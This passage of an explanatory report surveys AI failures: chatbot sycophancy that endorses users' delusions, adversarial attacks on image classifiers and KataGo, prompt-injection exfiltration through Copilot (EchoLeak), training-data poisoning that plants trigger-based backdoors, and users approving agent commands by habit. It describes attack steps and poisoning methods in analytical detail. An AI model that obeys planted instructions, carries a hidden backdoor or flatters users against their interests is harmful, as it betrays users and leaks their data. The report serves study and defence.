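Sycophancy now varies widely between models. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models more than 3,000 messages designed to invite unjustified agreement, and the models gave it at rates from under 0.2% to 48%. All 14 agreed more often when a short profile of the user came directly before the message. The average increase was 7 percentage points, but it was 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. In 2025, OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a general effect. These results suggest there is one, although the profiles were synthetic and may have been more explicit than a chatbot's real memory of a user.

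On average, the models also agreed without justification with 34% of messages from users who seemed closed to correction, compared with 14% of messages from users who invited disagreement. The models may therefore be less likely to object when a user most needs to hear an objection.

Scores like these depend heavily on the test. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites evidence that a model may appear much more or less sycophantic depending on whether the user asks a question or makes an assertion. It adds that researchers usually use another model to score the answers without checking whether people agree with its scores. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did check, and their automated scorer matched human judgements on about 92% of examples. That level of agreement is adequate for telling 48% from 0.2%, but not for ranking models whose scores differ by a percentage point or two.

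### The lawsuits

Lawsuits against OpenAI concern far more serious harm than any experiment has measured. Yang and colleagues report that the suits followed high-profile cases linked to sycophancy, including cases of reinforced delusions, a teenager's suicide and a murder-suicide. On 2 May 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that behaviour like the update's can raise safety concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour.

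The lawsuits' claims are allegations, and the experiments neither prove nor disprove them. Cheng and colleagues studied adults and chose minor conflicts to avoid distressing anyone. They showed that flattery can change what an average person thinks about an argument with a friend. The plaintiffs must show that a chatbot contributed to a particular person's death or breakdown, which requires evidence about that person's conversations, health and circumstances. Among hundreds of millions of users, some will suffer a crisis regardless of what a chatbot writes.

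Research on chat records comes closer to the plaintiffs' claims but can't establish cause. *Characterizing the spiral* describes a study by Moore and colleagues in which conversations tended to continue longer when chatbots endorsed users' delusions. The endorsement may have kept people talking, but people with strong delusions may also talk longer and give a chatbot more delusional statements to endorse.

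### When agreement is what the user needs

Many users want warmth and deference, often with good reason. Someone who has just lost a parent may want comfort more than a correction, and someone planning a wedding is entitled to their own taste in flowers. A chatbot that argued about everything would be less useful and less pleasant. Naveed and Fain found that people rated the objective version of their chatbot as less respectful and less satisfying than the other versions, although it was instructed to be respectful. In a second study, on writing emails, people who used the objective version produced final drafts no better than those of other participants.

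However, the objective version was much more reliable under pressure. When a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer, it was accurate 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the ordinary version and 9% for the most agreeable one. Users did not rate the agreeable versions significantly higher than the ordinary one, so a developer would apparently gain little approval by adding flattery but could lose some by removing it.

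The argument from users' wishes is strongest when people know what they are getting. Someone who asks for encouragement and receives it has no reason to complain. The participants who described an approving chatbot as "objective" thought they were getting an independent opinion, so their high ratings do not show that they would have chosen flattery if they had known it was flattery.

Developers now try to distinguish justified agreement from sycophancy. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI committed to testing for sycophancy before each release and to letting concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when user trials look good. It also promised users a choice of personalities. Changing a model's tone need not affect its accuracy, but results from Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that developers have to check, because training a model to sound warmer can also make it agree with more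 false beliefs.

A developer that measures only sycophancy could eliminate it by making its chatbot disagreeable. Anthropic therefore also tracks what it calls "wet blanket" responses, which are overly discouraging, dismissive or moralizing. In June 2026 it reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was much less sycophantic than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but gave slightly more of these responses.

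## Go programs beaten by odd play, and why people expect strong systems to be strong everywhere

Someone who knows an image classifier's parameters can often make it mislabel a photograph with high confidence by changing the photograph too slightly for a viewer to notice. Such altered photographs are the best-known kind of adversarial example. The arithmetic of a very simple model explains how such small changes can have such a large effect.

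### How small changes add up

A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who can change each input by at most ε can raise the score the most by adding ε to every input with a positive weight and subtracting ε from every input with a negative weight, because every change then raises the score.

**largest change in score = ε × (sum of the absolute values of the weights)**

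A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Suppose these values run from 0 to 1 and every weight has a size of 0.01. Image files usually store 256 levels of each colour, so changing each value by two levels, which is very hard to see, gives ε = 2/255. The score then moves by 2/255 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 11.8. If σ converts scores to probabilities, as it did for reward models, that shift can raise a probability from 0.3% to 99.7%.

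Random noise of the same size moves the score by only about 0.03, because about half the changes raise it and half lower it, so they mostly cancel. What remains grows with the square root of the number of inputs, and that square root is about 388 here. A model can therefore work well on grainy photographs and still fail on one that an attacker has altered by less than the grain.

Deep networks are not linear, but for small changes to a given image they often behave almost as if they were. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy used this fact in 2014 to devise the fast gradient sign method:

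**x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))**

Here x is the image, y is its correct label, and L is the model's error on it. The gradient ∇ₓ L is the rate at which the error changes as each input increases, so it has the same role as the weights in a linear model. In their best-known example, changing each input by about 0.007 changed the model's label from "panda" at 58% confidence to "gibbon" at 99%. Later attacks take many smaller steps and recompute the gradient at each one.

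Attackers need a model's parameters to calculate the gradient, but an image that fools one model often fools others, so they can prepare the image on a model of their own. They can attack language models in a similar way by adding text.

### Patterns that predict the label but mean nothing to people

The arithmetic does not explain why training produces models with this weakness, or why one image can fool several of them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue that photographs contain faint patterns that predict the label but people can't see or wouldn't use. Training favours any pattern that reduces the error, so different models learn the same patterns, which an attacker can alter without changing what a person sees.

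To test this, the researchers altered photographs so that an existing model put each one in a randomly chosen category. If the model classified an altered dog as a cat, they labelled it a cat, although it still looked like a dog. They then trained a new model only on images of this kind. The new model classified about 63% of ordinary test photographs correctly, where guessing among the ten categories would give 10%. It could have learned to do this only if the alterations contained real information about the assigned categories.

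These patterns resemble the shortcuts that X-ray models learned, but testing on data from elsewhere may not reveal them. If a faint pattern predicts cats in ordinary photographs everywhere, a model that relies on it would pass such a test and fail only when somebody tampered with the pattern.

Critics accept the experiment but dispute how much it explains. In a reply in *Distill*, Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that fooled a model but taught a new model nothing useful, so at least some are simply bugs. In 2023 Ang Li and colleagues reported that the patterns were much less useful to models trained by other methods, such as learning without labels. Both kinds of adversarial example probably exist, and the disagreement is mainly about which is more common.

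### Beating KataGo

A program that outplays every human in a game of pure skill might seem much harder to fool than an image classifier. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 by 19 grid, each trying to surround more of the board. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, a free program first released in 2019, learned the game mainly by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then looks ahead from those suggestions.

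In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program, the adversary, to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its parameters. The adversary could only make legal moves, so its adversarial examples were board positions it steered the game into.

The first adversary exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. It got KataGo to pass while KataGo was still behind under the scoring rules for computer Go. This worked only when KataGo searched little or not at all, and the researchers blocked it by forbidding early passes. They then trained a second adversary, which found a more serious weakness. It builds a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround it with a ring, and then surrounds the ring. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but lets it be captured and loses the game.

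| Positions KataGo searched per move | Second adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

When KataGo searches 4,096 positions per move, it is already much stronger than the best human players. Searching 10 million positions takes over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. For most of a typical game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and that estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. Anyone who relied on it to decide when to step in would have no time to act.

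The adversary learned to beat KataGo, but it is a poor Go player that loses to amateurs. Training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

People can copy the adversary's strategy. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of his own against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without a computer's help. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a lead with which a human professional would beat practically any opponent. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, describes the strategy as simple enough for an amateur. Other players have used it against several other leading programs.

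Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo for about three years by then, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the weakness before. Good players tend to test a program with good moves, and KataGo was superb against those.

### What the defences achieved

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%, from positions with such rings. The original adversary soon won almost no games. But after Wang and colleagues trained it further against the improved network, it won 47% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

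*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested a later version of that defence and two others. One alternated nine times between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. A convolutional network builds up its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, while a vision transformer can relate distant points directly. The researchers then trained a new adversary against each defended program.

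| Defence | New adversary's win rate, with 65,536 positions searched per move |
|---|---|
| Training on ring positions (network of May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

The first two defences helped somewhat, since the undefended program had lost 82% of games even when it searched a million positions. They also increased the computation needed for a successful attack. But all three winning adversaries still used rings, which differed in size and shape in ways that hardly matter to a human player. The defended programs had learned to handle the rings they encountered in training but not the general idea, which a teacher can explain to a novice in minutes.

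A likely reason is that rings seldom arise when a program plays itself. It learns to judge ordinary fights well from millions of examples, but it has few examples of the many forms a fight around a ring can take. KataGo's developer, David Wu, had suggested that the weakness comes from convolutional networks, which judge groups by a local rule that fails on large rings. The transformer's defeat is evidence against this being the full explanation, although the transformer was a weaker player than KataGo and had much less training.

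Another adversary exploited a weakness unrelated to rings. It got KataGo to give away two stones in a position where a rule against repeating earlier positions prevented it from recapturing them. The adversary won 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but did worse against deeper search.

Tseng and colleagues chose Go because a robust Go program should be easy to build. An attacker has few legal moves, and making a program harder to exploit need not make it worse at the game. A system that interprets photographs or text has neither advantage, so their results give little reason to expect that greater ability alone will remove such weaknesses elsewhere.

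### Go programs in 2025 and 2026

Combining convolutional and transformer layers may work better than using either alone. In 2025, Ju, Wu and colleagues, in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, inserted transformer layers between convolutional ones. On 24 games from the original attack, the estimated probability that the attack would succeed fell from 70% to 24%, and the mixed network also played better in general. But those games were fixed in advance, and Ju and colleagues did not train a new adversary against their network in these tests. Earlier defences had also done well against old attacks but failed once somebody trained a new adversary.

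KataGo has continued to improve. Its training site announced strong new networks in March and April 2026, and AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* describes a later release based on transformers. No published study appears to have trained a new adversary against these networks, so it is unknown how well they would resist one. In Go Magic's undated interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu lists circular groups among the things Go programs still struggle with.

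In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, beat KataGo by two games to one, as Kwon (2026) reported in the newspaper *Segye Ilbo*. His two-stone head start was worth an estimated 18.5 points, according to the *Hong Kong Economic Journal* (2026). He had five hours for the deciding game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. The newspaper describes that game as a contest over territory without fierce fighting, so Shin seems to have won it with ordinary good play. He needed a two-stone head start to win this way, while the researcher who used the ring trick could win even after giving KataGo nine stones.

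### Why one impressive answer is misleading

A person who can beat a Go champion can almost certainly see when an opponent is surrounding their stones, because people usually master the easy parts of a skill before the hard ones. Psychologists have found since the early twentieth century that people who do well on one kind of mental test also tend to do well on others. It is therefore reasonable to judge a person's general competence from one impressive performance. This inference is much less reliable for a model, whose abilities depend on its training data and methods and need not develop in the human order.

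Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied this inference in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* They collected 18,972 examples, across 79 kinds of task, of how seeing an answer to one question changed people's expectations about another. The changes were regular enough for a program to predict. The researchers then calculated how well various language models would do on the questions people would choose to give them. When mistakes had serious consequences, the more capable models sometimes did worse, because their successes encouraged people to use them on questions the models would get wrong.

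An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a right answer gains one point and a wrong one loses ten. Users know what a weak model can do, so they give it only 50 of 100 questions, and it gets 48 right, scoring 48 − 20 = 28 points. A stronger model could answer 85 of the 100 correctly, but users trust it with all of them, and it scores 85 − 150 = −65. The better model does more harm because users cannot tell which 15 questions it will get wrong.

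In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave 758 management consultants realistic consulting tasks and let some of them use GPT-4. On 18 tasks that suited the model, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced much better results. In another task, designed to be beyond the model's ability, consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet that was misleading unless they also read the interview notes closely. About 84% of those without GPT-4 got it right, compared with 70% of those with GPT-4 alone. Among those who had also received a short introduction to using it well, 60% got it right, perhaps because the introduction raised their confidence more than it improved their judgement.

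Newer models have long surpassed those tested in 2023 and 2024, and a current one might well solve the brand problem. But the second *International AI Safety Report* still described the leading systems as uneven in February 2026. Each new model also changes which tasks are safe to delegate, so what a user learned about the last one may mislead them about the next.

### Whether easy mistakes put people off

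A mistake on an easy task is a useful warning, because it shows that tasks that are easy for people are not always easy for the system. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people heed this warning. In the study, 577 US adults saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. One, three or five of the attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on further tasks, which paid 50 cents for each success.

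Under the bidding rules, people did best by bidding exactly what the chance was worth. Average bids were 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. People who had seen the tool fail on easy diagrams bid 23 cents, and those who had seen it fail on hard ones bid 25, a difference that could be random variation. The researchers had expected mistakes on easy diagrams to reduce bids more, since earlier studies had found that easy mistakes lowered people's estimates of a system's accuracy.

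The bids also changed less than the tool's record seemed to justify. A tool that succeeds nine times in ten is worth 45 cents per attempt, 20 cents more than one that succeeds half the time, but the bids differed by only six cents. Part of the reason may be that participants had to write the tool's instructions themselves and doubted their ability to do so. The experiment also presented the diagrams roughly in order of difficulty, so the pattern of errors was easy to spot. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may tolerate an odd pattern if they can learn it, as they do with calculators, which are very good at arithmetic but can't do anything else. Weaknesses like KataGo's are harder to learn because years of normal use may never reveal them.

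### Altered images that affect people too

Having a person look at the original image seems to be a good safeguard against adversarial examples, because the alterations exploit patterns that people do not use. But in 2018 Elsayed and colleagues found that images altered to fool several classifiers also led people to make more mistakes when they saw each image for less than a tenth of a second.

Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) removed the time limit and showed people two altered versions of the same photograph. They asked, for example, which looked more like a cat, even if the photograph contained no cat. Slightly more often than chance, people chose the version altered to make a classifier label it a cat, even when no colour value had changed by more than two levels out of 255. This does not show that the changes would make people mistake a vase for a cat, since they only had to choose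 between two versions. A wrong label from the classifier probably influences people far more than the altered pixels do.

### Measuring attacks on the person and the machine together

Security researchers have mostly measured whether an attack fools the model. In *Position*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025) argue that researchers should measure whether it changes the final decision, because a person may notice the error and overrule the model. They searched a list of 9,275 papers on adversarial examples from 2021 to 2025 and found only nine that dealt meaningfully with human factors. Their filter used keywords and similarity scores, so it may have missed some.

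They also argue that an attacker should consider timing. In their simplest model, the user trusts the machine until an attack succeeds, and decides alone after that. The table applies this model to ten tasks with one attack, using two sets of error rates.

| Ordinary error rates | Expected errors if the attack comes first | If it comes last |
|---|---|---|
| Machine 20%, person 10% | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| Machine 10%, person 20% | 2.8 | 1.9 |

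Fan and colleagues used the first pair of rates in their simulation, where a late attack does more damage. An early attack backfires because it makes people stop relying on a machine that is less accurate than they are. If the machine is more accurate than its user, attacking early works better, because the loss of trust does more harm than the original error. An attacker who can attack twice may do best to wait until the user trusts the machine again before the second attack.

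These results come from equations and simulated users, under the assumptions that the altered inputs never mislead people directly and that one bad error is enough to end a user's trust. The people in the diagram experiment were far more forgiving. They still bid an average of 21 cents for a tool they had seen fail half the time.

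## Assistants that obey planted text, and the people who let them act

An attacker may be able to mislead a language model just by putting instructions in plain English where the model will read them. The instructions can be in an email or web page the model reads during use (prompt injection) or in its training data (data poisoning). Both attacks can do more damage now that many models work as agents that search files, send messages and run commands for their users.

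### Instructions and data in one stream

Ordinary software can keep commands separate from data. When someone types their name into a web form, a well-written program passes it to the database as data, so the database will not run it even if it contains a command. A language model has no such separation, because the developer's instructions, the user's request and any retrieved documents reach it as one sequence of text, and it predicts what comes next from all of it.

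Developers can mark where a document begins and ends, and train the model not to follow instructions inside it. But the marks are also text in the same sequence, so the training makes obedience less likely without ruling it out. The model can't ignore the document either. If a colleague's email asks for figures by Friday, an assistant listing the user's tasks should include that request but not send the figures.

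### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could steal data through Copilot by sending an employee one email. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how the attack worked.

The email looked like normal business text, and nothing happened when it arrived. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal material. The planted instructions led Copilot to put sensitive details into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's app automatically tried to load the image, which sent the details to the attacker's server.

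The attack could expose anything Copilot could retrieve for that employee, including emails and internal files. It got past a classifier meant to detect injected instructions, a filter meant to remove outside links, and a list of approved sites the app could load content from. The list failed because it included a Microsoft service that would fetch content from outside addresses on request.

Even a careful employee would have had little chance of noticing. The instructions also kept Copilot from mentioning the email, so the only visible sign might have been a broken image.

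Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, a month before Aim Security published it, and customers did not have to do anything. Microsoft reported no known attacks on customers, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft rated the severity of what an attacker could have done at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5.

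Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection extracting data from a production AI system. That claim needs qualifying, because *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw, discovered in February 2024, that gathered data from a user's inbox and hid it in a link. The data left only if the user clicked the link. EchoLeak required no click, so a suspicious user lost that last chance to stop the theft.

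Researchers found a similar flaw, ShadowLeak, in ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, and OpenAI fixed it in August 2025. The stolen data would have left from OpenAI's servers, so a company monitoring its employees' computers might have had no record of it.

### How often injections succeed

Developers now publish success rates for such attacks. The GPT-5.6 figures below come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, and the Claude figures come from The Decoder.

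| Model | Test | Attacker's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | User types the attack directly | About 0.05% |
| Three GPT-5.6 models | Attack hidden in emails, web pages, files and other material | 2.94% to 3.77% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Security firm Gray Swan's general test, after 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | The same Gray Swan test | 5.5% |

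The tests differ too much to rank the companies. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test it covers.

A small success rate still matters because an agent may read thousands of messages, and sending one more costs an attacker almost nothing. If each hostile message succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then after *n* of them

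**chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

An agent that handles 10,000 messages, of which one in 100 is hostile, faces 100 attacks.

| Success rate per attack | 10 attacks | 100 attacks | 1,000 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 3% | 26% | 95% | Nearly 100% |

The outcomes of repeated real attacks are not independent. VentureBeat reports figures from early 2026 for a model operating a graphical interface without extra safeguards. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6%. If the attempts had been independent, about eight would have been enough to reach that level, so some scenarios must have been much harder to attack than others. With safeguards, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was still 57.1%.

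These rates also don't measure the chance of a breach in practice. Most real attackers are probably less skilled than the people and programs that write test attacks, but a determined attacker can keep trying until something works.

A measured rate of zero leaves some doubt too. If the true rate were 2.3%, an attacker would fail in all 129 browser scenarios about one time in 20. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

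### A few hundred poisoned documents

Developers take much of their training text from the public web, where anyone can publish. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how many planted documents it takes to create a backdoor. They trained 72 models from scratch on text that included 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to teach the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on models of every size, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The models wrote normally when the trigger was absent.

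Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control some percentage of the training text, such as 0.1%. The table compares that assumption with the result, using the poisoned documents' average length of 1,680 tokens (words or pieces of words).

| Model's parameters | Training text | Documents in 0.1% of the text | Documents that sufficed | Their share of the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
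| 600 million | 12 billion tokens | About 7,000 | 250 | 0.0035% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | About 155,000 | 250 | 0.00016% |

Bigger models are trained on more text, but this doesn't protect them, because an attacker needs to plant a fixed number of documents rather than a fixed percentage of the text. A larger collection also draws on more websites, which gives an attacker more places to plant 250 documents.

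Clean text probably does little to undo the backdoor because it almost never contains the trigger, so the model learns nothing from it about what should follow the trigger. Larger models also learn more from each example, which may offset any dilution by clean text.

Souly and colleagues chose a backdoor that produces gibberish, which is a nuisance, because they could measure it during training. The result doesn't show that 250 documents could make an agent leak files in a chosen situation, since complex behaviour may take more examples to learn. They also didn't test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a text predictor into a safe assistant. When they continued training another model on clean text, a backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German slowly weakened.

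They came closer to real harm by poisoning the later training. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, learned to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. The poisoned model did about as well as a clean one on standard tests. Web users can't edit this kind of data, but developers often buy it from contractors, and an attacker could infiltrate one.

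### When clean data strengthens the poison

Clean data can even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a small model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The 5,000 resulting lists contained no German. Earlier research had found that a model can still pick up another model's traits from such unrelated output if both started as the same model.

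A fresh copy of Qwen3-8B trained on these lists alone never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users. A copy trained on the mixture answered 72% of questions in German when the prompt mentioned Michael, and none when it did not. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps did not produce this behavior.

Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean lists resolve an ambiguity. In the poisoned data, the name and the number task always appear together, so the model can attribute the German tendency to either. Attributing it to the task takes a smaller adjustment, and then nothing shows in ordinary conversation, where nobody asks for number lists. The clean examples contain the task without the tendency, so the model has to attribute it to the name. Their simplified formula for the share of the trait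 that appears in conversation with the trigger is

**L = 1 / (1 + c/P + c/(a + qC))**

Here *P* and *C* are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* runs from 0, when the clean data is for an unrelated task, to 1, when it is for the same task. The constants *a* and *c* represent how hard it is to link the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively, during training. With *P* = 5,000 and the researchers' illustrative values *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, the formula gives the following results.

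| Clean examples added | L, same task (q = 1) | L, unrelated task (q = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 3% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 3% |
| 100,000 | 76% | 3% |

The researchers picked the constants for illustration, so the table's closeness to the measured 72% is not evidence for the theory. Other test results fit the theory better. Removing the names from all the examples eliminated the German answers, and so did replacing the clean lists with general instructions.

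The same thing happened with harmful behaviour. Clarke and colleagues trained the model on examples of an assistant gaming the marking criteria of small tasks, each with an instruction to do so. Under that instruction, 6.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were harmful or otherwise misaligned, compared with 4.3% before training. When four-fifths of the training examples were clean ones with an ordinary instruction, the figure rose to 15.7%, but it stayed at 4.5% under the ordinary instruction.

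A developer who tests a suspicious batch of data by training a trial model on it alone could therefore find almost nothing, approve the batch, and create a backdoor by mixing it with good data. This is consistent with the 2025 results, because the models Souly's group trained from scratch always had plenty of clean text for contrast. But Clarke and colleagues mostly tested two small language models on data they had built themselves, and nobody has shown the effect in the full training of a large model.

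### Approving by habit

Agents that can run commands usually ask the user for permission first. Anthropic acknowledges in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that people stop paying close attention to what they approve, much as hospital staff tire of alarms. Resilient Cyber cites figures showing that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approved 93% of permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the rate at 97%.

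A high approval rate does not prove carelessness, because nearly all the requests are harmless. If one in 1,000 is dangerous, someone who approves every request without reading it is right 99.9% of the time, and so sees no reason to start reading.

Anthropic tested the attention of 1,053 paid testers by replacing one permission request, partway through a coding session, with a clearly dangerous command that could not actually run. It then gave the same commands to "auto mode", in which a classifier reviews the agent's actions and blocks risky ones.

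| Reviewer | Dangerous commands blocked, out of 1,053 |
|---|---|
| Testers | 143 (13.6%) |
| Auto mode | 937 (89.0%) |
| At least one of the two | 943 (89.6%) |

Testers blocked about 17% of the commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. They had blocked six of the 116 commands that auto mode let through, so a second reviewer who has stopped reading adds almost nothing.

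Anthropic published these figures to justify making auto mode the default. The testers also had less to lose than developers working on their own projects, who might catch more because a mistake could delete their work. Still, the commands were obviously dangerous, so lack of skill probably doesn't explain the 86% miss rate.

Data from real use are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

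Many users avoid permission requests entirely. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without asking, and many of those rules allowed almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. Users get fewer interruptions right away, and any harm comes only if something goes wrong. A user who trusts the agent may also forget that anyone whose text it reads can try to direct it.

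### The Binance theft

People also judge software and data by where they seem to come from. A programmer may install a package because an assistant recommended it, even if the assistant made up the name, and an engineer may run a coding test because a recruiter sent it.

On 29 October 2026, attackers stole about $6.34 billion in digital assets from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. According to Binance's preliminary account, an engineer downloaded a malicious technical test during a fake recruitment process. A tampered developer download and Binance's internal AI tools also helped the attackers reach the devices of engineers who worked on its wallets, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026). From those devices, they reached a service that authorises transfers.

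How much AI contributed to the theft is disputed. *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened* (Landymore, 2026) blamed employees' "vibe coding" in its headline, a slang term for letting AI write code with little review. *Binance’s incident report puts developer access in focus* (Makhana Mornings, 2026) notes that the company's report does not establish that an AI planned or carried out the theft.

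In Binance's account, the AI tools are only one part of the sequence, so the headline probably overstates AI's role. Fake job offers and tampered downloads work on people whether or not they use AI. The theft also need not have involved prompt injection, because an intruder who controls an engineer's computer can use the engineer's tools directly. The AI tool may still have made the attack faster or taken it further, since anyone who hijacks a tool with broad access gains that access. To judge how much the tool mattered, investigators would have to establish whether the attackers could have reached the wallet engineers without it. The account comes from Binance and is subject to independent review.

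Cabral (2026) reports in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* that Binance has since rebuilt systems and cancelled credentials connected with the affected engineers. Cancelling credentials removes an intruder's access even if nobody has noticed the intruder, which warning staff about fake recruiters does not do.

### Limiting what an agent can reach

The most dependable defences are designed to work even when an injection succeeds and nobody is watching. EchoLeak required Copilot to be able to read an outsider's email, read private data, and produce an answer that could send data out. Removing any one of these abilities would have stopped the theft, however persuasive the email was.

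| What the company removes | Effect on an attack like EchoLeak | What users lose |
|---|---|---|
| Outside emails from Copilot's sources | The instructions never reach the model | Answers based on customers' or suppliers' emails |
| Access to confidential files | The attacker can steal only less sensitive data | Answers about those files |
| Automatic loading of outside content | The data stay inside the company unless the user clicks a link | Some images and previews |

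Reddy and Gujral recommend this principle, known as *least privilege*: giving a system only the access its task requires. They report that Microsoft introduced options to keep Copilot from using outside communications in some contexts. Their other proposals include labelling outside text so that the model treats it only as information. Labelling takes less work but gives weaker protection, because the model may still follow instructions in the labelled text.

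A coding agent can run in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment from which it cannot reach other files or the internet. Ordinary software enforces the boundary, so an agent acting on a planted instruction or a backdoor cannot cross it unless that software has a flaw. Anthropic describes its sandbox as safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability. Users in a hurry may prefer to turn the checks off.

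Auto mode requires less of users but gives a weaker guarantee. Anthropic designed its classifier never to approve sending code or passwords to outsiders, but the classifier is itself a model and can misjudge an action. Apollo Research, a British safety company, attacked the classifier with synthetic examples, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. In another evaluation, which Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Those attempts repeated 72 scenarios ten times each, so they were less varied than the total suggests.

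Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to working systems. That may be more realistic than reviewing every command, because users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. A plan gives users something substantial to disagree with, and they see far fewer plans than permission requests.

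## What the cases have in common and where they differ

All eight cases combine a machine fault with a human tendency, but the checks that should have caught the faults failed for different reasons.

| Case | Machine fault | Human tendency | Why the check failed | Who bore the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical images | Shortcuts, such as chest drains | Automation bias | One film does not reveal which cue the model used | Patients, though no study has traced a case |
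| Sepsis alarm | Distribution shift and label leakage | Alarm fatigue | Seven in eight alarms were false | Patients and overstretched staff |
| Uber test car | Changing labels erased a pedestrian's movement | Complacency | The driver was looking down and the alert came too late | Elaine Herzberg |
| Face recognition | Lookalikes in huge galleries | Confirmation bias | Witnesses judged the same likeness as the software | People wrongly arrested |
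| Invented cases and packages | Hallucination | Automation bias | A lawyer explained away a failed search | Courts, clients and the lawyers |
| Flattering chatbot | Sycophancy | Enjoying agreement | Users' ratings rewarded the fault | Users and people close to them |
| KataGo | Adversarial positions | Expecting all-round strength | Good players tested it with good moves | Hardly anyone |
| Assistants and agents | Prompt injection and backdoors | Approving by habit | Nearly all requests were harmless | Owners of the data within reach |

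These cases attracted attention because something went wrong, so they can't show how people usually respond to a machine's answer. For that, researchers also have to count the cases in which the machine was right.

### Correction rates on 3,957 questions

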